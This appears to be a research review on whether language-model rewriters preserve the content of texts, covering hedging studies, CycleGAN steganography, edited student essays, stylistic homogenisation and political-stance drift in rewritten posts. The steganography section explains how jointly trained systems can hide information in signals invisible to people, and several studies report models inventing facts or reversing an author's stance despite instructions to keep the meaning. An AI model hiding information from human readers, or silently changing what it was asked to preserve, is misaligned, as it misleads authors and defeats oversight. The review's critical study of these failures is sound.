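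These directions make sense if the rewriter changed the content. A weaker claim is compatible with more evidence, which makes it easier to support and harder to refute. In one example, "46.6% of participants" became "approximately 46.6%", which would also be true if a table showed 46.5%. The request for caution also conflicted with the added instruction. One variant asked the rewriter to soften strong claims, which it can't do while keeping every claim as strong as it was.

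Wu and colleagues tried to determine whether the shifts came from changes of content or from tone alone. They used a rule to find cautious rewrites with a hedge just before a number, a unit or a comparison. They removed these, which were 26.3% of the cautious rewrites, and recalculated the shifts for one verifier. The increase for supporting images fell only from 0.062 to 0.055, and for refuting images it barely changed. Verifiers may respond to the cautious tone itself, but the rule could also have missed subtler changes of content. Wu and colleagues concede that such a filter cannot catch them all.

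Most verdicts stayed the same, because the verifiers were usually so confident that a shift of a few hundredths made no difference. But some shifts were large. One verifier's score fell from 0.9 to 0.0 when the rewriter changed a claim that a model "excelled" in writing to "attains peak performance", a stronger claim that the evidence may not support. The averages are therefore reassuring about the typical sentence but of little use for judging a particular one.

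Four researchers from the team then judged whether rewrites kept the meaning. In difficult cases, their rule was that the meaning had changed if any possible evidence could support one version but not the other. This is two-way entailment in a form that people can apply to tables and figures, and it is stricter than the usual request for a judgment. The people who wrote the rule apparently didn't follow it everywhere. The guidelines don't allow "20% better" to become "approximately 20% better", but they do allow "consistently outperforms" to become "arguably outperforms", although a table with four wins and one loss would seem to support only the second.

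The annotators made 391 judgments on 282 rewrites and found the meaning preserved in 81.8% of them. The figure was lowest, 74.5%, for rewrites meant to appeal to reviewers. It was 78.1% for cautious rewrites, but this sample excluded rewrites with a hedge before a number, so the true share is probably lower. The remaining rewrites in the sample differed from the original by a single inserted word.

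Two annotators judged each of 109 rewrites and agreed on 78.9% of them, but they chose "preserved" so often that they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.25. The published figures imply that at least one annotator found a change in 30 of these rewrites and that both found one in only 7. Individual annotators reported changes at rates from 4.7% to 32.7%. Wu and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to one label being much more common than the other, and which was 0.71. That supports their view that changes are uncommon, but someone who wants to know which sentences to check needs annotators to agree on individual cases.

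### Maps that hide photographs

The tests so far compare two texts. *Cycle consistency* instead requires a second system to undo the first system's rewrite. If one translator turns English into German and another turns the German back into the original English, the German must have contained the information in some form. A builder can train both systems on this requirement without defining content or collecting matched pairs.

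The best-known example comes from images. CycleGAN, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2017, learns from one collection of aerial photographs and one of maps. As *Recent Advances of Image Steganography with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) explains, it trains a network F that turns photographs into maps, together with a network G that turns maps into photographs. The *cycle-consistency loss* is

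L_cyc(F, G) = E_x ‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + E_y ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

Here x is a photograph, y is a map, E denotes an average, and ‖·‖ measures the difference between two images. The first term is small if converting a photograph to a map and back gives nearly the same photograph, and the second is small if converting a map to a photograph and back gives nearly the same map. Returning every image unchanged would make both terms zero, so CycleGAN also has *adversarial losses*. These penalise F if another network can tell its maps from real ones, and G if another network can tell its photographs from real ones. In this report's terms, the adversarial losses correspond to S, and the cycle-consistency loss is meant to replace M.

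Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, had a trained CycleGAN turn a photograph it had not seen into a map, then reconstruct the photograph from the map. The reconstruction was nearly identical to the original, even in details that were not visible in the map. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, gives the example of black dots on a white roof. The dots reappeared in the reconstruction, although that part of the map looked plain grey.

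The network had encoded the details in colour variations too faint for people to see. Chu and colleagues made these variations visible by amplifying the map's contrast. They observed the effect with nearly every photograph, and when they trained CycleGAN on other kinds of images.

The loss function made this outcome likely. Many photographs correspond to the same map, because a map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of each tree. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are two such photographs and that F turns both into the same map m. G can return only one image for m, so

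‖G(m) − x₁‖ + ‖G(m) − x₂‖ ≥ ‖x₁ − x₂‖ > 0

A map with no hidden information therefore always leaves some reconstruction loss. F can reduce that loss further only by making the two maps slightly different, and the adversarial loss discourages only differences that the other network detects.

The same argument applies to text. Many drafts correspond to one good rewrite, so a rewriter and a reconstructor that learn together can lower their loss by developing a shared code. To preserve the delay that B omits, the rewriter could write "Tuesday" when the source mentions a delay and "on Tuesday" when it doesn't. The reconstructor would then restore the delay, but a human reader would not learn of it. A paragraph with ten places where either of two synonyms would work can carry ten such signals, enough to distinguish 1,024 messages. Text has less room for hidden detail than an image, but one or two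 such signals are often enough to encode the implications that a rewriter tends to lose.

A system may therefore recover information that a person can't read. A builder can reduce this risk by using a reconstructor that never trained with the rewriter and so hasn't learned any private code. But a capable outside model may restore information that the rewrite left out. If it has information that the budget was due the previous Friday, it can restore the delay from B even though B doesn't mention it.

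It is also unclear what the reconstructor should recover. Exact recovery of the draft would require the rewrite to preserve the clumsy wording that the user wanted to remove. The builder would therefore have to require only that the reconstruction match the draft's content, M(G(F(x))) = M(x), which needs M, the function that cycle consistency was supposed to replace.

### Content as whatever stays the same

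We might be able to say which changes leave content alone even if we cannot say what content is. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after we crop it or shift its colours. Many systems learn by giving the original and the altered version the same representation. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen et al., 2021) shows when this training separates content from style.

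They assume that hidden variables produce each observation x through an unknown function f. Some of these variables, c, are content and the others, s, are style. An alteration changes the style and produces a second observation:

x = f(c, s) and x′ = f(c, s′)

The learner sees only x and x′. It trains an encoder g to minimise

E ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² − H(g(x))

The first term makes the encoder give both versions the same output. An encoder that always returned the same numbers would satisfy it, so the second term, the entropy H, rewards outputs that vary as much as possible across the data. Together they lead the encoder to keep everything the alterations leave unchanged and discard the rest. The theorem is that, in the ideal case, g(x) = h(c) for some invertible function h. The output then contains all of the content and none of the style, though the numbers may be arranged in an unfamiliar way.

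The proof needs several assumptions. The hidden variables are continuous, and f is smooth and invertible, so different combinations of content and style never produce the same observation. Every alteration leaves the content exactly as it was. Each style variable has some chance of changing, and when it does, it can take any value in a range around its old one. The encoder's output must have as many dimensions as there are content variables. The proof allows style to depend on content, as it does in emails, where the subject influences how formal the writing is.

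Under these assumptions, whoever chooses the alterations decides what counts as content, so the learner doesn't discover it. If we treat the source and A as two versions of the same text, the delay counts as content. If we add pairs like the source and B, the delay becomes style, and if we add pairs like the source and C, blame does too. A builder who generates pairs by the easy method of replacing one short word at random would sometimes pair the source with D, and the encoder would learn to ignore whether the committee approved the budget on Tuesday. In the sentiment-transfer benchmark, the same decision classifies a reviewer's opinion as style.

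This is still progress for some purposes, because collecting acceptable edits can be easier than writing a definition, and the theorem guarantees that nothing else gets lost. But the guarantee requires pairs with exactly the same content, and with text somebody has to certify that. If four researchers with written guidelines disagree about which claims have changed, the pairs they approve will include some that others would reject. Hoche and colleagues avoid relying on such judgments by assuming that all correct answers to a question are equivalent.

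If "the contents" means what the author intended, invertibility is also a problem, because two different intentions can produce the same text. The secretary in the first section wrote that the committee did not approve the budget until Tuesday, but meant that by Tuesday it still had not approved it. A colleague who meant that the approval came on Tuesday would have written the same sentence. No encoder that receives only the text can tell the two intentions apart.

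## Student essays edited by language models

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared students' revisions of their own essays with a model's revisions of the same drafts, using the students' revisions as evidence of what they meant. It concluded that language models consistently change the intended meaning of a text, even when asked only to correct its grammar. Two other studies of AI rewriting concluded that the content survives and the style changes. The three studies disagree more about which changes count as changes of content than about what the models did.

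### Five instructions and a human comparison

The essays come from ArgRewrite-v2, a collection that other researchers made in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. 86 university students each argued for or against self-driving cars in a piece meant for a local newspaper. An expert commented on each first draft, including its claims, evidence, reasoning and word choice, and the student then wrote a second draft.

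Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the expert's comments to three small models: OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, Google's gemini-2.5-flash and Anthropic's claude-haiku. (Their charts list claude-haiku as version 3.5, but their sample essays list it as 4.5.) They used five instructions: revise the essay generally, make minimal edits, correct the grammar, finish the essay from its first paragraph, and expand on its ideas. They also tried the instructions without the comments.

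To measure how far each essay had moved, they computed embeddings of the drafts and plotted them along the two dimensions in which the essays varied most, with an arrow from each first draft to its revision. The students' arrows are short and point in many directions, while the models' are longer and mostly point the same way, towards a part of the chart that contains no student essay. All three models showed this pattern, though gpt-5-mini moved the essays furthest and claude-haiku least.

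A second measure compares how often each word occurs. If P and Q are the word frequencies of two texts, their *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

where H is the entropy. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if both texts use the same words equally often and 1 if they have no word in common. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Under the general instruction, claude-haiku's revisions averaged 0.476, and many of gpt-5-mini's scored above 0.7.

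The models also changed the kinds of words in the essays. Under the instruction that Abdulhai and colleagues call minimal, adjectives increased by 40 to 87% and pronouns fell by 31 to 56%. The students rarely changed the share of any word class by more than 5%. In the general revisions, words with positive associations increased by 37 to 54% and words with negative associations by 24 to 38%.

### Perks, cons and "perhaps"

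These figures show that the models changed much of the text, but not whether they changed the students' arguments. Abdulhai and colleagues rely on examples to show that. In one, a student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". The student's sentence contained no grammatical error, but Claude-haiku, asked for a grammar edit, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that "America is not ready for self-driving cars until we can implement them efficiently".

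The model apparently replaced two casual words with more formal ones but swapped their positions. The student claimed that the perks of self-driving cars don't outweigh the cons, whereas in the edited sentence the cons don't outweigh the perks. Both can be true only if the two weigh the same. The edited sentence is also a poor argument, because it gives a reason in favour of self-driving cars as the reason America isn't ready for them. A careful reader would notice the muddle but would probably blame the student.

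The other changes are easier to miss. Removing "perhaps" turns a tentative conclusion into a flat assertion. The edit also adds two points the student hadn't made. Its new "until" clause implies that better implementation would make the country ready, and it mentions the advantages people would then reap. But the edit still concludes that America is not ready yet, so a check of only whether the essay was for or against self-driving cars now would find nothing wrong.

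The sample essays in the paper's appendix contain changes in the other direction. One student concluded that self-driving cars "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help". gpt-5-mini's grammar edit made this only "likely", and only "in the near term". Its supposedly minimal edit of the same essay replaced the conclusion with "serious trade-offs". Another student described a group of friends crashing on a slippery road, without saying why. The general revision made the road icy and added "impaired driving judgment" as one of the causes.

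These are clearly changes of content, even without a theory of meaning. But Abdulhai and colleagues chose the examples as illustrations and did not count how many of the edited essays contain such errors. The claim that models alter meaning *consistently* therefore depends on the measurements.

### What the models were asked to do

According to the appendix, the instruction for "minimal" edits was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count". This limits the essay's length but not the amount of editing, so a model could follow it and still replace every sentence. Consistent with this, claude-haiku's average word divergence with the expert's comments was higher under the "minimal" instruction (0.570) than under the general one (0.476). The experiment therefore doesn't show that models ignore a request to change as little as possible. None of the five instructions includes a request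 to preserve the meaning, either.

The grammar instruction, "Revise this essay for grammar", matches its label more closely. But in the main experiment the model also received the expert's comments, many of which were about the argument. A model that acts on a comment about weak evidence will change the content, even if it was told to revise for grammar. One sample suggests that this happened. In the second draft, the student added a passage about people who fear that the cars might malfunction, and gpt-5-mini added one about software failures and hacking in its grammar edit of the first draft. The expert had probably asked for opposing views.

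The results without comments support this explanation, because models given only a draft and a request to fix its grammar stayed fairly close to the draft. In one of Abdulhai and colleagues' two embeddings, grammar edits without comments moved the essays by 0.010 to 0.013, depending on the model. Edits with comments moved them about three times as far, by 0.033 for gemini-2.5-flash and 0.042 for gpt-5-mini. In the other embedding, grammar edits without comments moved the essays by 0.039 for gemini-2.5-flash and 0.051 for gpt-5-mini, while the instruction to rewrite at a similar length moved them by 0.347 and 0.240.

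The comments don't explain the larger shifts under the other instructions. When the models had to rewrite at a similar length, leaving out the comments slightly increased the shift for gemini-2.5-flash and reduced it for gpt-5-mini. The changes in emotional language were even larger without comments.

A change in style can also shift an embedding. The parallel arrows rule out random variation, but models that all make student prose more formal would produce parallel arrows even if they kept every claim. Word divergence has the same weakness as a simple count of shared words, and it also ranks the contradictory rewrite D closer to the committee sentence than the faithful rewrite A.

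The students' revisions are a questionable standard for preserving content, because the students were trying to improve their arguments. In the first draft, the student who described the accident weighed both sides and said they wouldn't buy a self-driving car. The second draft opposes making such cars popular at all and adds that they would destroy jobs and make travellers less mindful. It keeps most of the old sentences, so it would count as a light revision by a measure of wording. The general revision by gpt-5-mini shifted in favor of the technology, supporting its "continued development and careful integration".

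In this case the model and the author took the same draft in opposite directions. Abdulhai and colleagues propose that a writing assistant should produce roughly what the person would have written with enough time and effort. The model failed by that standard, but meeting it would have required turning a hesitant essay into an opposing one. That is a reasonable aim when someone asks for help with an argument, but not when they ask for better wording and the same contents, because they have already decided what to say.

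The editing study's firmest result is that models replace much more of a student's wording than the student does. In its examples, the new wording sometimes reverses a reason, removes a hedge or invents a fact. The study didn't test how often this happens when the user asks the model to keep the meaning.

### Essays about money and happiness

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a study in which people could decide how to use a model. They recruited 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o-mini. Before analysing the results, they divided the second group into 28 light users and 27 heavy users, based on how much they had relied on the model. The light users reported that the model had written less than 40% of their text, and the transcripts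 supported this. Many light users only asked for information or advice.

GPT-4o then classified each essay as answering yes, answering no or staying neutral. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote without AI. This is a relative increase, so a 30% share would become about 51%. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice. Light users' ratings were similar to those of people who wrote without AI.

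The study assigned people to the two groups at random, but those with access to the model chose how heavily to use it. People with no strong opinion about money may be more willing to let a model write for them, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. A fair test of the model's effect would compare all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not. If light users wrote neutral essays at the same rate as people without AI, the relative increase in neutral essays across all 55 would be about 34%, and a sample of 100 might be too small to distinguish that from chance.

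Abdulhai and colleagues infer that the essays failed to convey what heavy users thought. But the questionnaire before the task covered writing and AI, not money, so the essays can't be compared with users' earlier opinions. One heavy user, whose essay the paper presents as an example of neutrality, had told the model to argue that people need some money for basic needs but that money alone can't make them happy. This balanced view may have been the participant's own, or it may have come from the model, which had just listed a similar idea among possible approaches. A study that recorded people's opinions before they saw any suggestions could distinguish between these explanations.

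The loss of voice is less open to this objection, because participants judged it themselves. It is also unsurprising that people who had a model write most of an essay did not feel that it was in their voice. More surprisingly, heavy users were not significantly less satisfied with their essays. Abdulhai and colleagues describe these users as equally satisfied, which is a little too strong, since a comparison between groups of 45 and 27 could easily miss a moderate difference. The participants were also paid eight dollars to write and may not have cared much whether the essay sounded like them.

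Even so, the result is a reason not to use satisfaction as a proxy for M. Someone who trained a rewriter on ratings like these would get little or no signal that it was removing the writer's voice, even though the writers noticed the loss and reported it when asked.

### Two studies that found the content intact

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, concludes by contrast that rewriting by language models retains the core content but makes people's styles more alike. Of its more than 880,000 texts, about 778,000 are Reddit stories, local news articles and research abstracts that the researchers did not rewrite. The styles of these texts became more uniform after the release of ChatGPT. The timing suggests but cannot prove that rewriting was the cause.

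For a controlled test, they had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. They scored each text's complexity and compared the variance of the scores before and after. The variance fell by 21 to 50%, so the texts became more alike in complexity, though not necessarily simpler. The exception was when Llama 3 corrected the syntax and grammar of the abstracts, which raised the variance from 0.0090 to 0.0111.

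Cosine similarity is the evidence that content survived, with 87% of the scores between originals and rewrites above 0.95. Like other similarity scores, these are consistent with a faithful rewrite but also with one that contains a small, serious error. In a sample from Sourati and colleagues, a narrator struggles against leather straps in a wooden chair. In the version for academic readers, the straps squeak "during attempted movement" and "limited torsional mobility of the torso remained". This version keeps the straps, the chair and the squeak, but loses the narrator's fear and the word "I".

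Sourati and colleagues then tested whether a program could still infer a writer's traits after the rewrite. They trained classifiers on original texts by people whose age, politics and personality they knew, and applied them to the rewrites. Accuracy fell for every trait. For age group, it dropped from 0.351 to 0.260 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely above the 0.244 expected from guessing. The classifiers' errors also leaned toward judging the writers of rewritten texts to be older, male and Democrats.

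They also report that rewriting erased some known links between word choice and personality, but part of this evidence is weak. For example, the correlation between valuing loyalty and using words about friends became statistically non-significant, but it fell only from 0.075 to 0.060.

The second study, *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026), used stronger models. In March 2026, van Nuenen had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. One of the three prompts was "Please improve the following story while preserving its meaning", which is almost exactly the request that gives rise to this problem. Each of the 13 features of style that van Nuenen measured changed in the same direction for all three models. Contractions such as "can't" fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. GPT-5.4 changed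 the stories least and Gemini most.

To check that the content had survived, van Nuenen used MiniLM, one of the embedding models from the student essay study. The average similarity between stories and their rewrites was 0.84 to 0.90, depending on the model, compared with 0.22 for random pairs. Van Nuenen took this as confirmation that the models changed mainly the form, while Abdulhai and colleagues treated movement in the same embedding space as a change of meaning. The texts and instructions differed, so the models may have kept more of the stories than of the essays. But neither study established how far a text can move in this space before its content has changed, so the distances can't show whether they did.

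The stories in van Nuenen's paper suggest that some content did change. One narrator worried about a stranger on a chat server "because I genuinely love to keep everyone around me happy", and felt pure happiness after cheering the person up. Claude moved the events to "one evening", turned the love of keeping people happy into an "almost instinctive need", and added that the narrator did not feel proud. These are new claims about the narrator's life. The prompt asked Claude to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone but didn't mention meaning, so Claude didn't ignore an instruction about it.

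More capable models released since March 2026 may make fewer outright mistakes, such as swapping perks and cons. But they won't necessarily keep more of the author's voice, because nothing in the request indicates that the voice matters.

### Hedges, reasons and voice

van Nuenen also measured how narrators present their experience. Under the prompt that asks the model to preserve the meaning, causal connectives such as "because" and "therefore" became rarer, by 0.47 standard deviations. Abstract nouns such as "situation" and "realization" became more common, by 0.58. Narrators described fewer actions and perceptions as they happened, and more often looked back on events with phrases such as "I now realize". In van Nuenen's interpretation, the narrator of a rewritten story already understands what happened and no longer reasons it out.

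The paper treats all of this as a change in voice and narrative stance. By the test of entailment, some of it is a change in content:

| Change | Example | Does it alter what the author claims? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing a hedge | "perhaps America is not ready" becomes "America is not ready" | Yes, the claim is stronger |
| Adding hindsight | The rewrite adds "I now realize" | Yes, it reports a realisation |
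| Removing a causal connective | "because" disappears | Yes, unless the context makes the reason clear |
| Removing the narrator | "as I struggled" becomes "during attempted movement" | Perhaps, if readers can't tell who moved |
| Expanding a contraction | "I can't stop crying" becomes "I cannot stop crying" | No |
| Removing clues to the author's age | A classifier guesses an older author | No |

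A count of connectives can't show how many reasons the rewrites lost. Readers often infer a cause from the order of two sentences, and a model can express one with a verb such as "led to". In one of van Nuenen's examples, contrary to the average, GPT-5.4 added a "because" to an account of a break-up where the writer had only described one event after another. To find lost reasons, somebody would have to ask readers of both versions why each thing happened.

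Hedges are a clearer case, because "America is not ready" is a stronger claim than "perhaps America is not ready". But many people write "perhaps" or "I think" out of habit or politeness, and an editor who removes it may bring the text closer to what they mean. The student who wrote "perhaps" also wrote "at this time", which suggests real caution. A rewriter that can't tell caution from habit does less harm by keeping the hedge, because an unnecessary "perhaps" only weakens the sentence a little, while deleting a necessary one commits the author to something she doesn't believe.

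The last two rows of the table are about voice in a narrower sense. Few people intend their spelling or punctuation to communicate their age, but readers still form an impression of the author from these clues. Whether the clues are part of the content therefore depends on whether "content" means what the author meant or what readers take away. Sourati and colleagues call such clues "arguably secondary to content" but also warn that losing them could make it harder to recognise depression from someone's writing. For example, a clinician reading a patient's diary needs the information that a rewriter would discard as style.

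The break-up story is a harder case. Its author describes the events in long, unpunctuated sentences, which van Nuenen reads as a sign of overwhelming distress. GPT-5.4's version keeps the facts, including that the author is "absolutely broken", but it sounds composed. The author may have chosen the breathless style or may have been too upset to write differently. If they were too upset, the style wasn't part of what they meant to say, but it was probably the best evidence in the text that what they said was true.

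Asking a model to keep the writer's voice works only in part. The prompt that asked the model to keep the author's voice and emotional tone reduced the average size of the 13 stylistic changes by 32%. It almost eliminated the fall in contractions and in descriptions of action, but first-person pronouns declined nearly as much as before. Causal connectives also still declined, and phrases of hindsight still increased. Van Nuenen suggests that such prompts are better at stopping a model from adding things than from removing them. The study did not include a prompt that asked the model to keep both the voice and the meaning.

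## Political posts rewritten under an instruction to preserve meaning

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) told nine language models to refine social media posts "while keeping the user's voice and meaning". They then measured whether each post still took the same position on a disputed question such as abortion or gun control. The positions shifted, mostly in the same direction across models from different companies, and some rewrites took the opposite position from the original post.

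Stance is only part of a text's content, since two posts can support gun control for different reasons. But outside the sentiment-transfer benchmark, hardly anyone would treat stance as style. A rewriter that changes an author's stance has failed, whether "the contents" means what the text says, what the author intended or what readers take away.

### The posts and the instruction

The texts came from two older collections in which people had labelled each text as for or against its topic. One has more than 3,600 tweets about abortion, atheism, feminism, climate change, Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. The other has more than 11,000 one-sentence arguments about abortion, cloning, the death penalty, gun control, marijuana legalisation, the minimum wage, nuclear energy and school uniforms. Abortion appears in both, so there are 13 topics in total.

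The nine models came from five families. They were a smaller and a larger model from each of Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, along with Mistral's Ministral 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-5.6-luna. People can download and run all of them themselves except gpt-5.6-luna.

Each model rewrote the tweets and turned the arguments into posts. A standing instruction asked for clear, concise posts of two or three sentences that kept the user's voice and meaning. The request came in three versions, which for tweets were to improve the post, to polish it, and to make it "more engaging". Making a post more engaging can conflict with keeping its meaning.

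The length limit may have caused some of the changes. Many of the tweets are only one sentence long, and the models often expanded them. One tweet says only that Christ became a slave to the cross so that men could go free. The larger Gemma model restated this, called it a reminder of "sacrifice and redemption", and added a sentence of thanks. The tweet's author may well agree with these additions, but they are not in the tweet.

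### How the stance score works

Tsirtsis and colleagues scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), using five embedding models. For each topic, they averaged the embeddings of the human texts in favour and of those against, which gave two reference points. A new text's score depends on which reference point it is closer to. If s₊ and s₋ are its cosine similarities to the "in favour" and "against" averages, one classifier's score is

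score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s₊ − s₋)/τ))

Here τ is a constant that sets how sharply the score reacts to a difference. The final score is an average over the five classifiers, with more weight for the more accurate ones. The *bias* of a rewrite is the score y of the new text minus the score x of the original:

β = y − x

Suppose that τ is 0.05 and that a post has similarities of 0.62 and 0.58. Its score is 0.69, so the classifier rates it as mildly in favour. If the rewrite has similarities of 0.65 and 0.57, its score is 0.83, and β is +0.14. A rewriter could produce many such differences and still be unbiased if the positive and negative values balanced out. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore estimated the average β for each model and topic, with a margin of uncertainty.

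### The direction of the shifts

Gemma's 12-billion-parameter model shifted the average stance on all six topics in the tweets, towards "against" on atheism and towards "in favour" on the other five. In the arguments, models also tended to move texts about the death penalty towards "against". The model families leaned in similar directions, much as the models in Abdulhai and colleagues' study moved student essays towards the same region of the chart.

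A model's stated opinion on a topic is a poor predictor of how it will edit posts about that topic. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked each model for a statement about each topic, which had to begin with "I believe that". They scored these statements and compared the scores with the editing bias. The correlation was 0.41, so the stated opinions account for only about 17% of the variation in bias. Atheism was an exception to the pattern.

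Many news reports described the shift as liberal. That fits the changes to posts on feminism, gun control and the death penalty, but Gemma also shifted posts in favour of both Clinton and Trump. A preference for positive wording could explain part of this, because softening hostile remarks makes posts about any politician more favourable. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models added positive words and, to a lesser extent, negative ones. Under either explanation, the rewrite weakens posts written as criticism.

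### Reversals and drift

The study found two kinds of change, which call for different remedies. In a *reversal*, the original and the rewrite fall on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. In *drift*, the score moves but stays on the same side. The main estimates of bias include only drift, because Tsirtsis and colleagues reported reversals separately.

Press coverage often mixed small shifts in meaning with reversals. A release from the Oxford Internet Institute, which led the study, stated that models "consistently changed the direction" of posts, then called these "small changes" in the next sentence. Qubit's *Az AI észrevétlenül megváltoztatja az üzeneteink értelmét, ami a közvéleményt is átformálhatja* (2026), whose headline describes imperceptible changes of meaning, gave as its first example a Qwen model that turned a denial that Jesus existed into the opposite claim, a change that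 an author who read the rewrite would surely notice. The Next Web's *AI writing tools can subtly steer public opinion, Oxford study finds* (2026) described drift more accurately, as a rewrite that "keeps your point, but tilts it".

The best-known reversal began as a sarcastic tweet to the United Nations: "ice cracking in the summer?? SO ALARMING. #climatechangehoax". In its version, Ministral invented new research on thinning Arctic ice, called it alarming and ended with "#ClimateAction". The score rose from 0.207 to 0.974. The model kept the word "alarming" but lost the irony, an implicature that was the whole point of the tweet.

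Some other reversals look more like a model avoiding an offensive message. One tweet asked whether the country was so desperate that it would consider "a 60+ woman as president". Qwen's larger model turned this into praise of experience and resilience, which raised the score from 0.035 to 0.985. Models rarely refused to polish a post. gpt-oss-20b refused 9% of tweets, and every other model refused under 2%. A refusal would serve the author better than a reversal, because she would know that the tool had not done what she asked.

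Reversals were common on some topics. The table gives the percentage of texts that four of the models each reversed. The first number in each cell is for texts originally in favour, and the second is for texts originally against.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3 32B | gpt-5.6-luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feminism | 0.4 / 60.8 | 1.2 / 41.7 | 1.1 / 35.7 | 0.9 / 18.8 |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4 / 56.7 | 4.1 / 36.7 | 3.3 / 28.6 | 0.6 / 14.9 |
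| Gun control | 0.2 / 31.6 | 1.7 / 22.5 | 1.4 / 14.7 | 0.6 / 20.8 |
| Death penalty | 21.8 / 0.3 | 13.8 / 2.1 | 15.4 / 1.0 | 11.2 / 1.6 |
| Atheism | 19.3 / 1.3 | 10.6 / 2.1 | 7.8 / 2.4 | 1.5 / 3.6 |
| Donald Trump | 7.9 / 7.7 | 4.0 / 8.5 | 3.7 / 7.7 | 2.7 / 3.6 |

By this measure, a post criticising feminism was more likely than not to support feminism after Gemma rewrote it, while a supportive post was almost certain to stay supportive. Most reversals went in the same direction as the model's drift, and including them did not change the main conclusions. Only a few dozen of the 361 climate tweets are sceptical, so the climate figures depend on a small number of texts, which each model rewrote many times.

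Drift is harder to see in a single post. One tweet said that liberals did not like Trump's rise in the polls. Ministral's version added that Americans "keep choosing him to lead" and that the path forward was bright. The score rose from 0.709 to 0.982. A check only of whether the post was for or against Trump would pass the rewrite, but an entailment test would fail it because the original doesn't support the additions.

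A reversal can be a smaller change than drift. A move from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as a reversal, while the move in the Trump example counts as drift. Still, an author who skims a rewrite before posting will probably catch a statement of the opposite view and miss a stronger version of her own. If authors do check, most of the changes that get published will be drift, so it makes sense to study drift separately. However, nobody in this study checked the rewrites. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest testing how biased editing affects whether people accept a model's suggestions.

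### How far to trust the score

On human-written texts, the classifiers matched the existing labels for 90% of the arguments and 87% of the tweets. Their accuracy was lowest on feminism, at 82%. Random mistakes at these rates could produce some apparent reversals, but they cannot explain why Gemma reversed 61% of the posts against feminism and under 1% of those in favour.

The score could be systematically wrong. Suppose that most human tweets against feminism are angry and most tweets in favour are warm. The averages for the two sides, which serve as reference points, would then differ in tone as well as opinion. A rewrite that calmed an angry tweet but kept its objection would move towards the "in favour" average, so the score would rise even though the author's position hadn't changed.

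Some of the published examples suggest that the score reacts to more than opinion. One person asked Hillary Clinton's campaign to stop emailing and added a hashtag promising to vote for her anyway. Qwen's cheerful version kept both the request and the promise, but the score rose from 0.718 to 0.984. The score measures how confidently the classifiers place a text on one side, so it rises when a rewrite makes the same opinion more obvious. In the atheism data, a tweet from someone people keep asking about becoming a vicar scores 0.231, although it takes no position on atheism. Gemma's version asks for prayers and scores 0.061.

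In one of two checks, Tsirtsis and colleagues built the abortion classifiers from tweets and tested them on arguments, then did the reverse. Accuracy was 83% and 84%, not far below the usual figures, so the classifiers also work on a different format. But people wrote both sets of texts, so this check doesn't show whether the classifiers are accurate on polished text from a language model, and nobody labelled any of the rewrites by hand.

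The other check added a political identity before Gemma's instructions, using seven settings that ranged from "You strongly support conservative views" through no identity to "You strongly support liberal views". As the identity became more liberal, the bias towards traditionally liberal positions grew. This was clearest in posts about Clinton, which became more favourable, and posts about Trump, which became less favourable.

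This is good evidence that the score responds to political slant, but weaker evidence about how much slant there is without an assigned identity. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high still registers weight gain, and a score that counts polish as support could pass this check in the same way. A more direct test would be to have people polish a sample of posts without changing the opinions, then score the results. If the scores moved as much as they did for the models, most of the measured drift would come from polishing. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that human participants would help to correct for the classifiers' errors.

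The climate and Clinton examples are clear reversals regardless of their classifier scores, but the estimates of how often reversals happen and how large the average drift is depend on those scores.

### When small errors point the same way

An author might reasonably accept a rewriter that makes her posts slightly more enthusiastic. To study what happens when many people accept such changes, Tsirtsis and colleagues added a rewriter to the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard model of how opinions spread. In it, each person repeatedly forms a new opinion from her original one and from what the people she follows have posted:

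xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ · xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) · Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · f(xⱼ(t))

xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion at step t, on the same scale from 0 to 1. λᵢ is her stubbornness, the weight she gives to her original opinion. Wᵢⱼ is the share of her attention that goes to person j, and f is what the rewriter does to an opinion. Without a rewriter, f(x) is just x. In the simplest version with one, f moves every opinion part of the way towards a fixed value ν:

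f(x) = m · x + (1 − m) · ν

The closer m is to 1, the lighter the edit. Substituting this into the first equation gives

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ · xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) · m · Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · xⱼ(t) + (1 − λᵢ) · (1 − m) · ν

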